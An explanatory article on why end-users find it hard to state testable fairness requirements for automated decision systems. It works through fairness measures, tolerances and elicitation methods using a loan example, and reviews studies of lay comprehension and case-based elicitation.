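# Why end-users find it hard to state fairness requirements for automated decision systems

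## What a fairness requirement is and what users are asked to state

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. To build one for lending, a bank starts with records of past borrowers. The German Credit dataset, a public collection widely used in fairness research, has 1,000 of them. Each record has 20 features, including age, savings, credit history and whether the person has a telephone, and a label of good or bad credit. A learning algorithm assigns each feature a weight so that the weighted total predicts the label as well as possible. The bank can then score new applicants with the same weights and approve those above a cutoff. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, trained a simple model of this kind on the German Credit dataset,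 and it correctly labelled 76% of the applicants in its test set.

The system is wrong about the other 24%. It refuses some people who would have repaid and gives others loans they cannot pay back. Arguments about its fairness are largely about whether these mistakes, and refusals in general, fall more heavily on some groups than on others. AI specialists and regulators have usually settled that question among themselves, but researchers increasingly put it to end-users. End-users are people without training in AI who either use such a system, like a loan officer, or are subject to its decisions, like an applicant. Those subject to its decisions are also called decision subjects.

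### From "be fair" to something an engineer can test

A requirement that says only "be fair" is too vague to implement. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a slightly longer one, that a loan system should ensure applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". An engineer would still have to guess what this means. "Treated fairly" could refer to how often the system approves people, how often it errs, or something else. "Financial background" could cover income, employment history or place of residence. The requirement also doesn't refer to lending law, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so nobody can check compliance. A bank that followed it literally would have to ignore income and debts, and could hardly lend.

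Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, define fairness requirements as explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statements of how a system should ensure equitable treatment. Verifiability matters most here, because two engineers who test the same system against the same statement should reach the same verdict. For that, the statement has to specify three things, which Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, describe as whom to protect, how to protect them, and to what extent.

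Users usually state whom to protect by choosing a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or age on which the law forbids discrimination, and then deciding which groups within it to protect. Work on the German records conventionally protects applicants under 25, but one participant in the study by Luo, Ghanta and colleagues wanted to protect those over 65 as well. Users state how to protect these groups by choosing a fairness measure (many papers call it a fairness metric), a formula that scores how equally a system treats groups or individuals. They state to what extent by setting a tolerance (commonly called a fairness threshold), the largest departure from perfect equality on that measure that still counts as fair.

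A requirement with all three parts might read: "Among applicants who would repay, the system must approve women and men at rates no more than five percentage points apart." Ramadan and colleagues say a requirement should also list the attributes that the system may use even when their use disadvantages a protected group. Their example is the driving test, which may lawfully exclude blind applicants. Their list of what a requirement should specify does not include a tolerance, but without one an engineer cannot tell an acceptable gap from a violation.

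### The measures, on one table of loans

Most of the difficulty comes from choosing a measure, as an invented example shows. One hundred people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 60 of them would repay, and in group B, 30 would. The share of a group that would repay is its base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
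| Approved among those who would repay | 54 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Approved among those who would not repay | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 62 (62%) | 41 (41%) |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 54 of 62 (87%) | 27 of 41 (66%) |

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. In symbols, P(approved | A) = P(approved | B), where P means "probability" and the bar means "given". The system approves 62% of group A and 41% of group B, so it does not meet this requirement.

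Equal opportunity requires that qualified people, here those who would repay, receive the favourable decision at the same rate in each group: P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). The system satisfies this requirement, with a rate of 90% in both groups. Predictive equality requires that the rate at which unqualified people wrongly receive the favourable decision be the same in each group. The system satisfies this too, with a rate of 20% in both. Equalized odds combines equal opportunity and predictive equality, so the system also satisfies it.

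Predictive parity requires that, among the people the system approved, the same share of each group be truly qualified: P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B). Some papers call it the outcome test. Here the shares are 87% for group A and 66% for group B, meaning that 13% of the loans to group A and 34% of those to group B go bad, so the system fails.

The same system is therefore fair by equalized odds and unfair by both demographic parity and predictive parity. Better engineering can't remove the conflict, because no system that approves anyone can meet all these measures at once when base rates differ. The best-known real case is a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, in which each side was right on a different measure. As Ramadan and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that the program's error rates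 were unequal, and Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that it satisfied predictive parity and was equally accurate across groups.

The measures also differ in what information a tester needs. Testing demographic parity requires only a list of decisions. Testing predictive parity also requires the repayment records of the people who got loans. Testing equal opportunity or predictive equality requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a bank never finds out, so engineers generally test these measures on past borrowers whose outcomes are on file. Equal opportunity is therefore harder to verify than equal approval rates, but users who ask for either are unlikely to know this.

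Conditional statistical parity is demographic parity among people who share a relevant feature, such as the same type of job. Suppose that 70 of the applicants in group A and 35 of those in group B have steady jobs, and that in both groups the system approves 80% of people with steady jobs and 20% of the rest. It then approves 56 + 6 = 62 people in group A and 28 + 13 = 41 in group B, as in the table. The system is fair by this measure despite the 21-point gap. This is an acceptable defence only if it is reasonable to expect borrowers to have a steady job, which is why the list of justified attributes matters.

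These measures all compare rates, so none of them protects any particular person. Two other measures apply to individuals and can't be worked out from the table. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's decision would stay the same if their protected attribute were different. In the version that researchers usually show to lay people, the tester takes a refused applicant from group B, changes the entry to group A, leaves every other feature alone and runs the system again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the system has failed for that person. Consistency requires that similar people receive similar decisions, so two applicants with nearly the same income, savings and credit history should not get opposite answers. Somebody has to decide which differences count and how much, and specialists have no agreed method for doing so.

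Fairness through unawareness, the simplest condition, requires that the system not be given the protected attribute. It places no condition on results. Such a system also passes the counterfactual test just described, since changing an entry that it does not read cannot change its answer. Yet it can still produce every number in the table, because other features may act as proxies, meaning that they correlate with the attribute closely enough to stand in for it. Ramadan and colleagues cite Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free delivery, which in 2016 left out some neighbourhoods with African American communities although it made no explicit use of ethnicity.

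### How much inequality still counts as fair

Tests almost never find exact equality between groups, even when a system has no bias. If a lender tossed a coin for each of 200 applicants, 100 from each group, the approval rates would differ by five or more percentage points about half the time. So a requirement needs a tolerance, and the most familiar one comes from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the loan example, the ratio is 41/62 = 0.66, so the system fails. It would pass if it approved 50 people from group B instead of 41.

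The rule covers employee selection and has no force over lending, but researchers borrow it as a benchmark. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, plans to rescind its guidelines containing the rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected that the rescission would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply the guidelines.

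Luo, Nakao and colleagues report a second convention among specialists, which allows a difference of up to 10% between groups. If this means ten percentage points, the two conventions set similar requirements in the loan example, where group B would need 50 approvals to satisfy the four-fifths rule and 52 to satisfy the second convention. They can conflict when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 10% of one group and 5% of another, the difference is only five points, but the second group's approval rate is half the first's, which fails the four-fifths rule. Anyone who states a tolerance must therefore say whether it limits a ratio or a difference, and few people without statistical training would think to do so.

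To measure tolerance, the researchers asked 26 lay people, as potential decision subjects in a credit scenario, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" They explained that 0% meant a perfectly fair result and higher figures meant more unfairness. The answers were strict. The average was 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign and other workers, both well inside either convention. Each average covers only five people, so the exact values mean little. The same percentage also means different things on different measures. On equal opportunity, 5% is a gap between two approval rates, whereas on counterfactual fairness it is most naturally the share of individuals whose decision may flip. A strict answer shows that a person takes fairness seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they had a particular quantity in mind.

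### Ways of asking

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want from a system, through either their stated or their implied preferences. A stated preference is what a person says a fair system should do, in their own words or by choosing a described rule. An implied preference is the rule that best fits a person's judgements of particular cases, systems or outcomes. An applicant who says "approve both groups at the same rate" has stated a preference for demographic parity. Another applicant may never have heard of that rule but still imply a preference for it by repeatedly choosing, from pairs of systems, the one whose approval rates for the two groups are closer.

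The most direct way to learn what users consider fair is to ask an open-ended question. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues began by asking 18 decision subjects what fairness meant to them, or how they would assess whether a credit model was fair by their own values. One participant replied that people with similar characteristics should get the same treatment, and later chose consistency as the measure of this. Another eventually chose equal opportunity for unskilled workers, meaning that among people with good credit, the model should recognise unskilled workers as creditworthy as often as everyone else. Together, the participants produced 47 testable criteria, most with tolerances between 0% and 20%.

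Each session lasted about 95 minutes. To help them state a requirement, participants had a sheet explaining every feature in the data, cards illustrating eight measures, and software with menus for assembling a criterion. When the software could not express an idea, a researcher helped to structure it and wrote the code on the spot. The study is good evidence that lay people can arrive at a fairness requirement with a great deal of help, but it is no evidence that they could write one on a form.

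Researchers can also describe a set of rules and ask people to choose among them. In the study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues, participants selected the features on which they did not want the system to discriminate and ranked them. They then matched each feature to one of eight measures or to their own definition, and set a tolerance. Because every answer already has the three parts of a requirement, an engineer can test most of them without further translation. The 26 participants made 128 matches. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times, and none chose demographic parity, the measure behind the four-fifths rule. However, people must learn the rules before they can choose among them. The whole session took nearly two hours, including an average of 55 minutes for the matching.

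Pairwise comparison avoids this teaching. A researcher shows the user two people, cases or systems and asks how they should be treated relative to each other, or which is fairer. For example, the researcher might compare the system in the loan table with a rival that approves 50 people from each group, of whom 2 in group A and 23 in group B would not repay. Preferring the rival is consistent with demographic parity, and preferring the original is consistent with equalized odds. But a person who prefers the original may only dislike bad loans, of which it makes 22 and the rival 25. Because one answer cannot separate these motives, the researcher asks about many pairs, works out which option each candidate measure would favour in every pair, and takes the measure that agrees with the most answers as the implied preference. The method can find only rules that the researcher included among the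 candidates.

A fourth approach gives people a model to adjust. They might reduce the weight on a feature or move a cutoff, see who is now approved, and continue until the results look right. Their final settings serve as their implied preference. Few tools allow this. Of the four systems for lay users that Luo, Nakao and colleagues compared, including their own, only one let users enter values that change the model. The other three showed users how a model behaves and recorded their opinions of it.

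### Who writes fairness requirements now

Ordinary software projects make little use of these procedures, judging by two studies of practitioners from late 2025. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. Asked how they collect fairness requirements, 11 described work on the data, such as balancing groups, cleaning records or removing outliers. Ten described discussions with stakeholders and experts, often including supervisors, colleagues and clients. Only one mentioned fairness measures. Ten said their organisation had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one of these explained that everything passed through internal meetings. For interpreting requirements, nine pointed to technical and domain experts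 and four to management.

Some of these professionals were unsure what fairness meant. One of them, discussing a covid-19 dataset, said that a model is fair if its accuracy exceeds 80%. The loan system above decides correctly for 169 of its 200 applicants, or 84.5%, so it would meet that standard despite its 21-point gap in approvals. The researchers recruited a small sample through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the counts are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. But they do show that someone can work on AI professionally without having a testable notion of fairness.

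Written guidance offers little help. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 65 items of grey literature (reports, blog posts and technical articles published outside academic journals). The most common definition of a fairness requirement was non-discrimination or equal treatment, which appeared in 18 passages from 13 sources. Eight passages from 5 sources defined it by a statistical measure, such as equal approval rates. The advice on managing fairness during a project was thinnest at the stage where somebody has to decide what the system should do. Only 14 passages dealt with requirements and policy, compared with 55 on training the model and correcting its bias.

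Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, trace vague requirements to knowledge about fairness being scattered across law, ethics and engineering, so that no one person has all of it. Asking end-users to state a requirement means asking them to combine this knowledge, usually in a single sitting.

There is no agreement on why end-users find it hard to state fairness requirements, but there are five main explanations. End-users may not understand the measures researchers show them. They may judge particular cases well but be unable to state the rule behind their judgements. They may want several things that no system can deliver together. The options they are given may leave out what they mean by fair. Or they may have no settled preference until somebody asks.

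## The view that users do not understand the fairness measures

One view is that people state poor fairness requirements because they misread the measures that researchers show them. Suppose a loan applicant chooses predictive parity, believing that it guarantees both groups the same approval rate. An engineer who implements this choice will equalise the share of approved borrowers in each group who repay, which may leave the gap in approval rates as wide as before. The requirement would be precise and testable but would not reflect what the applicant wanted.

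A measure's unpopularity is just as hard to interpret. Nobody chose demographic parity in the matching study by Luo and colleagues, but that counts as a rejection only if the participants understood the measure. If misunderstanding is the main obstacle, clearer explanations should improve people's requirements even if their values stay the same.

### Whether people can follow a rule

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested comprehension in two online surveys. They aimed for samples that resembled the US population in ethnicity and education. They presented each measure as a rule that a decision-maker must follow, to keep opinions about algorithms out of the answers.

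Study 1, in August 2019, tested 147 participants on one rule, demographic parity. Each participant read about a teacher rewarding art projects, a manager giving out staff awards or a manager hiring, and answered nine questions with the rule still in view. The mean score was 6.2 out of 9, and it did not differ reliably between the three settings. Two questions had four possible answers and seven had two, so someone guessing throughout would get about 4 right. Most people therefore understood much of the simplest measure, but not all of it.

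Study 2, in early 2020, had 349 participants and used only the hiring scenario. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or one of two versions of what they call equal opportunity. The false-negative version compares the shares of qualified men and women who do not get offers. The false-positive version, also known as predictive equality, compares the shares of unqualified men and women who get offers.

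Participants assigned to demographic parity read that "the fraction of male candidates who receive job offers" had to equal "the fraction of female candidates who receive job offers". Drawings of small human figures showed two outcomes that obeyed the rule. Participants then answered a question about whether the rule "always allows" the company to "send job offers only to the most qualified applicants". The correct answer is no, because if 100 men and 100 women apply and the company makes ten offers, five must go to each group, even if the ten best applicants are all women.

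Participants in Study 2 correctly answered, on average, 53% of the questions kept for scoring. Guessing would have produced between 38% and 44%, depending on the rule. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school, after the researchers controlled for which rule each person saw. If elicitation depends on understanding such rules, it will favour better-educated people, who are not the people most exposed to harm from biased systems.

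The false-negative version lowered scores by 0.11 compared with demographic parity. In the loan example, this rule requires the lender to refuse good borrowers at the same rate in each group. The lender refuses 10% of them in each: 6 of 60 in group A and 3 of 30 in group B. This is logically the same as approving 90% of good borrowers in each group, but it is harder to think about. The reader has to handle a negative and also imagine a company rejecting qualified people, when the purpose of hiring is to find them. Several participants wrote that they did not understand why qualified candidates were not hired. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the wording rather than the idea of equal opportunity. Saha and colleagues did not test the positive wording, so we can't tell from their data how much.

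### Confidence, private rules and approval

Asking users whether the explanation of a measure was clear is a poor way to tell whether they understood it. In Study 1, people who were more confident that they could apply the rule tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In Study 2 the relationship disappeared, although the typical participant still agreed that they were confident. Self-rated expertise in machine learning did not predict scores in either study.

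Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They tested 35 human resources employees, as potential users, and 35 job seekers, as potential decision subjects. Both groups used a dashboard that showed how fairly a program suggested vacancies to candidates. Participants' ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.26 with their scores on a comprehension test, but 0.51 with how comfortable they already felt with fairness measures. When people rate their understanding, they seem to report how familiar the material feels.

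Many people also do not apply the rule they are given. Saha and colleagues told participants in capital letters to apply only the given rule. Of the 348 who later described how they had answered, 148 said they had mixed it with their own idea of what the rule should be, and 26 said they had used only their own idea. Those who kept to the given rule scored 58% on average, compared with 47% for those who mixed the two.

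The researchers conclude that people substituted their own ideas because they did not understand the rule, rather than because they disliked it. Their evidence is that the substituters were worse at explaining the rule and, if anything, disliked it less. The cause could also run the other way, since a person with a firm idea of fairness may read a new rule as a version of it. Either way, someone who says yes to demographic parity may be endorsing a different rule. But half the sample also reported having some idea of their own about what the rule should be. An elicitation study would record that idea, which counts as a source of error in a comprehension test.

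In Study 2, people who understood a rule better liked it and agreed with it slightly less (the correlation was -0.11 for both). The pattern was clearer in Study 1, where people who disagreed with demographic parity had answered 7.0 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people who agreed with it. Some people who support a measure in an opinion survey may therefore not have noticed what it requires, such as passing over a better candidate. However, a correlation of -0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people, so teaching everyone the rule would probably not make a popular measure unpopular.

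### How far to trust the test

The scores are only as good as the questions, and in Study 2 some of the questions worked badly. The researchers checked them with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. For a test of k questions,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total scores).

If everyone guesses, getting one question right doesn't predict getting another right. The variance of the total scores then equals the sum of the variances of the individual questions, and alpha is 0. If the same people keep getting the questions right, total scores vary much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. It was 0.71 in Study 1, but in Study 2 it was 0.64 for demographic parity, 0.62 for equalized odds, 0.49 for the false-positive rule and 0.39 for the false-negative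 rule.

Saha and colleagues responded by dropping questions, separately for each rule, until every remaining question correlated acceptably with the total. This left seven of the nine questions for demographic parity but only four for the false-negative rule. The 0.11 difference between these rules is therefore between scores on two different tests. Guessing would yield about 43% on the demographic parity test and 38% on the other, which could account for part of the gap.

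One of the four surviving questions also contains a mistake, at least as printed in the paper's appendix. The correct option refers to more women than men being qualified, but explains this as more women having had "low net sales", when qualified applicants are those with high sales. A careful reader could therefore have had a good reason to reject the correct answer.

In any case, a low alpha could arise because people were so confused by the false-negative rule that they guessed, which would support the view, or because the questions were confusing. Study 2 is good evidence that many people cannot reliably work out what a fairness rule implies, but weak evidence about which rule is hardest.

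### Whether better formats help

Measures based on error rates are easy to confuse because they can divide the same number of people by different totals. In the loan example, 14 people in group B get loans they will not repay. They make up 20% of those who would not repay, which is the figure used for predictive equality, and 34% of those approved, which is the figure used for predictive parity.

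In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied how to present confusion matrices, which are tables that count a system's correct and incorrect decisions of each kind. When they showed one to 102 people, 98% had trouble with its standard labels, such as "false positive". For instance, participants were unsure whether "positive" meant that a defendant was labelled high risk or had really reoffended.

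The researchers then ran an experiment with 483 people, using COMPAS results for two groups of defendants. With the standard table, participants answered an average of 6.65 of 11 questions correctly. Replacing the labels with plain descriptions, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended", added 1.54 correct answers. A flow chart with the same plain labels added another 0.73.

Plain labels mainly helped people find numbers and predict how the system would treat a new defendant. They added only 0.23 correct answers on the four comparison questions, two of which asked for percentages with different denominators, and this gain could be due to chance. The flow chart, which shows which people are counted and out of which group, added 0.30 correct answers on the same questions. People did not feel that they understood better with the flow chart, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings.

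Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for longer. Their main remedy is natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages, such as "of 100 applicants in group B, 41 get loans, and 14 of those 41 do not repay". *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes how Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. When given conditional probabilities, 21% worked out the answer, rising to 87% after they were trained to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on communicating the risk of broken bones, lay people also find natural frequencies easier to understand than percentages, and drawings of 100 figures with some highlighted help further.

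Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 181 studies of graphics for health probabilities, 24 of which used animation or interaction. Overall, these features did not clearly improve comprehension over static pictures, and in some studies they made it worse.

These results suggest that designers can reduce misunderstanding, but they don't show that people will then understand a fairness measure. Saha and colleagues already used small whole numbers and pictures of people in Study 2, and scores were still low. To understand a measure, a person must read a rate correctly and also work out what happens to applicants when a decision-maker has to equalise it.

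The dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues tested is the most recent attempt to present whole measures. Human resources specialists helped design it, and it gives each of four measures a plain name, a one-sentence definition and an example. Participants took a tutorial of about nine minutes before the first comprehension test, then spent about 17 minutes on tasks with the dashboard. The median comprehension score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. Employees and job seekers did about equally well.

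These percentages are not comparable with those of Saha and colleagues, because six of the nine questions required written answers, which are harder to guess. Questions about the dashboard's overall fairness score, a weighted combination of the four measures, carried 72% of the marks, and defining measures carried only 16%, so a low score partly reflects difficulty with this particular dashboard. Still, companies might give this kind of tool to staff, and most people could not explain how it worked after a first session. Verheyden and colleagues point out that the developers of earlier tools for lay people, such as the interactive one in *EARN Fairness* (2024), assumed without testing that users understood the measures.

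### Following a rule and stating one

Even a perfect comprehension test would measure whether people can deduce the consequences of someone else's rule, while eliciting requirements depends on whether they can say what they want. Someone who fails every question about the false-negative rule may still say that a bank should not turn away reliable women more often than reliable men, which is the measure called equal opportunity in ordinary words.

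Verheyden and colleagues provide some evidence that recognizing the correct interpretation of a fairness measure and being able to explain it are separate skills. Before the tasks, they asked participants about the impact ratio, the ratio of selection rates behind the four-fifths rule. Forty of the 70 participants picked the correct interpretation from a list, but 16 of those 40 scored zero when they had to explain the measure in their own words. Of the 30 who picked incorrectly or not at all, 11 got full marks for their explanation. Asking these participants to choose from a menu of measures would therefore have overestimated what some of them understood and underestimated what others did.

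Participants could also find a problem without understanding the measures that revealed it. When asked to name the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice, 42 of the 70 answered correctly. Time spent on the task predicted success, but comprehension scores did not. This means that users who understand little of the measures can still contribute one part of a requirement, namely whom to protect. The result does not show that participants could judge whether a gap was acceptable, because the dashboard made the task easy by displaying which groups had the worst scores.

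People who understand a measure can still give answers that an engineer cannot use. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers about software that predicts which children are at high risk of abuse. They explained demographic parity with pictures and asked whether the software should satisfy it to be fair. One social worker approved but added that the rates did not have to match exactly. One parent held nearly the same view, that similar rates would be ideal but not essential, yet answered no. Another parent answered no because they thought forcing the rates to match would be manipulation.

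These people disagreed about what the question meant, so a clearer explanation of demographic parity would not have helped. Cheng and colleagues recommend that researchers specify whether they are asking if a measure is necessary for fairness, sufficient for it, or something developers should have to enforce.

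## The view that people can judge cases but cannot state the rule

If people struggle to state any rule at all, better explanations of the measures won't help much. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, hold that people "often cannot elucidate their conceptions of fairness" but can identify particular situations as fair or unfair. A loan applicant may not know what a fair lender should do in general, yet be sure that this lender should not have refused her and approved her neighbour. On this view, researchers should collect judgements of cases and let software work out the rest.

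The argument rests partly on an analogy with machine learning. Nobody can write a simple rule for predicting who will repay a loan, so engineers train a program on examples instead. Jung and colleagues think fairness may also lack a simple formula, in which case researchers who offer people only formulas will never find out what those people want.

A complaint from tennis illustrates the view. In the 2018 US Open final, the umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she said to him, and the player James Blake tweeted that he had said worse without being penalised. Blake compared two people and saw unfairness without defining it. His complaint does imply a rule, that the same conduct should bring the same penalty, which is close to the measure called consistency. But he gave no way to measure how bad one player's words are compared with another's, and he could hardly have written one down.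 The view is most convincing on this point, because although many people can say that similar cases deserve similar treatment, few could list the features that make cases similar and give each a weight.

### Tacit knowledge and moral perception

Requirements engineers, who find out what a piece of software must do, call such unspoken knowledge tacit. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, define it as what a customer knows but, for whatever reason, never conveys to the analyst. The case closest to the claim about fairness is a customer who cannot fully express the knowledge and says something related instead. For example, an art historian who wanted software for attributing paintings told the analyst that he used the connoisseurship method. The analyst did not know the term, and learned of the procedure behind it by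 asking. Ferrari and colleagues describe many such exchanges from 34 simulated interviews, but they present these as the basis for a point of view, not as a rigorous study. If follow-up questions can bring out tacit knowledge, people who cannot state a rule at first may be able to do so later. People may also leave knowledge unspoken for other reasons. *Unknown Knowns: Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2011) says that they may withhold it for their own advantage, fail to see its value, or not realise that they have it. It is unclear how common the problem is. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, reports tacit knowledge as a difficulty, but none of the earlier studies it compares had identified it.

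Jung and colleagues also liken their view to moral perception, the philosophical theory that people know some moral facts by perceiving them, without deriving them from rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* gives the example of someone who comes home to find a stranger harming an elderly person for entertainment, and sees that it is wrong. On this view, people draw general principles from many such judgements. The principles may be hard to write because people grasp moral patterns as wholes, "not specified by a list of the constituent properties and relations", as the philosopher Robert Audi puts it in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Perception*. A loan record, however, is a list of properties, and someone who compares two records on a screen does not see anyone being wronged. Critics object that moral perception cannot explain judgements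 about described or imagined cases. Its defenders reply that they claim only some moral beliefs come from perception. Jung and colleagues don't need to settle this dispute, because their method requires only that people can judge a case before they can state a principle, whether by perception, emotion or intuition.

### From judgements to a model

The method starts with pairs of people the system has to decide about. A participant gives one of four answers about each pair, and each answer constrains the probabilities of a favourable decision. Here p(Alice) is the probability that the system approves Alice.

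| Answer | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The system must treat Alice and Bob the same way | p(Alice) = p(Bob) |
| Alice must do at least as well as Bob | p(Alice) ≥ p(Bob) |
| Bob must do at least as well as Alice | p(Bob) ≥ p(Alice) |
| The system may treat them differently | none |

An equality is the same as two inequalities, one in each direction, so every answer can be stored as zero, one or two ordered constraints. A one-way constraint can express merit, which a consistency requirement cannot. For example, if Alice has a better credit history than Bob, a participant can insist that she does no worse than him while allowing her to do better.

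The constraints apply to people's chances of approval because the method produces a weighted mixture of models. A person's chance is the combined weight of the models that would approve them. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxes what participants said, and the difference can be large. Suppose half the weight is on a model that approves only Alice and half on a model that approves only Bob. Each has a 50% chance, which satisfies a requirement that their chances be equal. But if the lender draws one model and applies it to both, exactly one of them gets a loan.

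Requiring every constraint to hold exactly would be impractical, so the engineer has two ways to loosen them. The first, γ (gamma), is the gap allowed on any one pair. Suppose a participant said that Alice must do at least as well as Bob, and the system gives Bob an 80% chance of approval and Alice 50%. With γ at 0.1, the excess violation is

0.80 − 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.20.

If Alice had the 80% chance and Bob the 50%, there would be no violation, because the participant did not ask for Bob to do as well as Alice.

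The second, η (eta), is a budget for the total excess violation across all pairs. Each violation is weighted by the share of participants who wanted the constraint, and the total is divided by the number of pairs shown. If six out of ten participants wanted the constraint protecting Alice, and the researchers showed 50 pairs, her case uses 0.6 × 0.20 / 50 = 0.0024 of the budget. The system may therefore leave Alice at a disadvantage if it treats enough other pairs well. If η is zero, no excess violation is allowed, so a constraint that one participant wanted is as binding as one that all ten wanted.

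Software then looks for the most accurate mixture of models, D, within these limits:

minimise error(D), subject to

p(i) − p(j) ≤ γ + α(i, j) for every pair, and

sum of w(i, j) × α(i, j) / number of pairs shown ≤ η,

where α(i, j) is the excess violation and w(i, j) is the share of participants who want person j to do at least as well as person i. The software trains a model, raises the penalties on the constraints that it breaks, trains another model under the new penalties, and repeats. The final mixture averages over all the rounds.

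A solution always exists, because a system that approves everyone or refuses everyone satisfies every constraint. Jung and colleagues accept this because they take fairness to mean equal treatment and leave correctness to the learning algorithm. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after the 1960s campus protests at Columbia University that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else.

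An engineer can test any system against the resulting list of constraints. But participants don't choose γ or η, so the engineer still sets the tolerance.

### What 43 students asked for

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using the COMPAS data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each student read about the data and the prediction task, then saw 50 pairs of defendants, chosen at random from about 17 million possible pairs, and said whether the system should treat the two defendants in each pair equally. The records listed each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and the severity of the current charge, but not whether the defendant later reoffended. The students got no guidance on fairness, so they could, for example, ignore race or discount the records of minorities because of overpolicing.

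The students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 each. The researchers took each student's constraints separately, set η to zero, and varied γ from 0, where the two people in a constrained pair must have identical chances, to 1, where the constraints have no effect. Without constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of defendants. The most demanding constraints raised this to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness with a slight loss of accuracy. For others, each reduction in unfairness lowered accuracy about as much as mixing the best model with random guesses would have.

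Part of this variation came from how many constraints a student chose. With γ at 0.3, the number of constraints had a correlation of about 0.69 with the error, so it accounts for roughly half of the differences between students. But among students who chose about 16 constraints, the error still varied by nearly eight percentage points. The number of constraints that pair a defendant who reoffended with one who did not had a weaker correlation with error, 0.489, even though a model that treats such a pair alike must be wrong about one of them.

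Jung and colleagues conclude that the nature of the constraints matters, but they did not analyse which features students relied on. One possible explanation is that a constraint affects more people than the two in the pair. Suppose a model adds up weighted features, and a student wants the same score for a 20-year-old with no previous offences and a 45-year-old with three. This fixes the weight of age relative to previous offences for every defendant. Two students with the same number of constraints could therefore reduce the model's accuracy by very different amounts.

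The researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints, set γ to zero and varied η, so that the software could choose which constraints to break. The error rate returned to 32% when the average violation was about 25%. They infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. This is exact only if the software broke some constraints completely and satisfied the rest, because many partial violations could produce the same average.

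The finding is also less encouraging than it sounds. If a model can satisfy three quarters of the constraints and be as accurate as one trained with no regard for fairness, those constraints restrict it very little. Many would hold by chance, since any model that sorts people into two classes gives the same prediction to at least half of all random pairs. An engineer who dropped the remaining quarter would mostly be dropping the constraints that could have changed someone's prediction.

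### Whether the study supports the view

The students neither used COMPAS nor were subject to its decisions, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change COMPAS. They suggest that a proper study would ask people such as prison inmates. The students could say only whether two people should be treated equally, so the study did not test whether people can use the one-way answers that the method also allows. The researchers also do not report whether students would have given the same answers twice.

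A more basic problem is that the students judged cases but nobody asked them to state a rule, so the study did not test whether they could. A student who looked only at previous offences might have been able to say so in a sentence. The study is good evidence that software can build a model from case judgements, but it does not show that those judgements differ from the rules the students would have stated.

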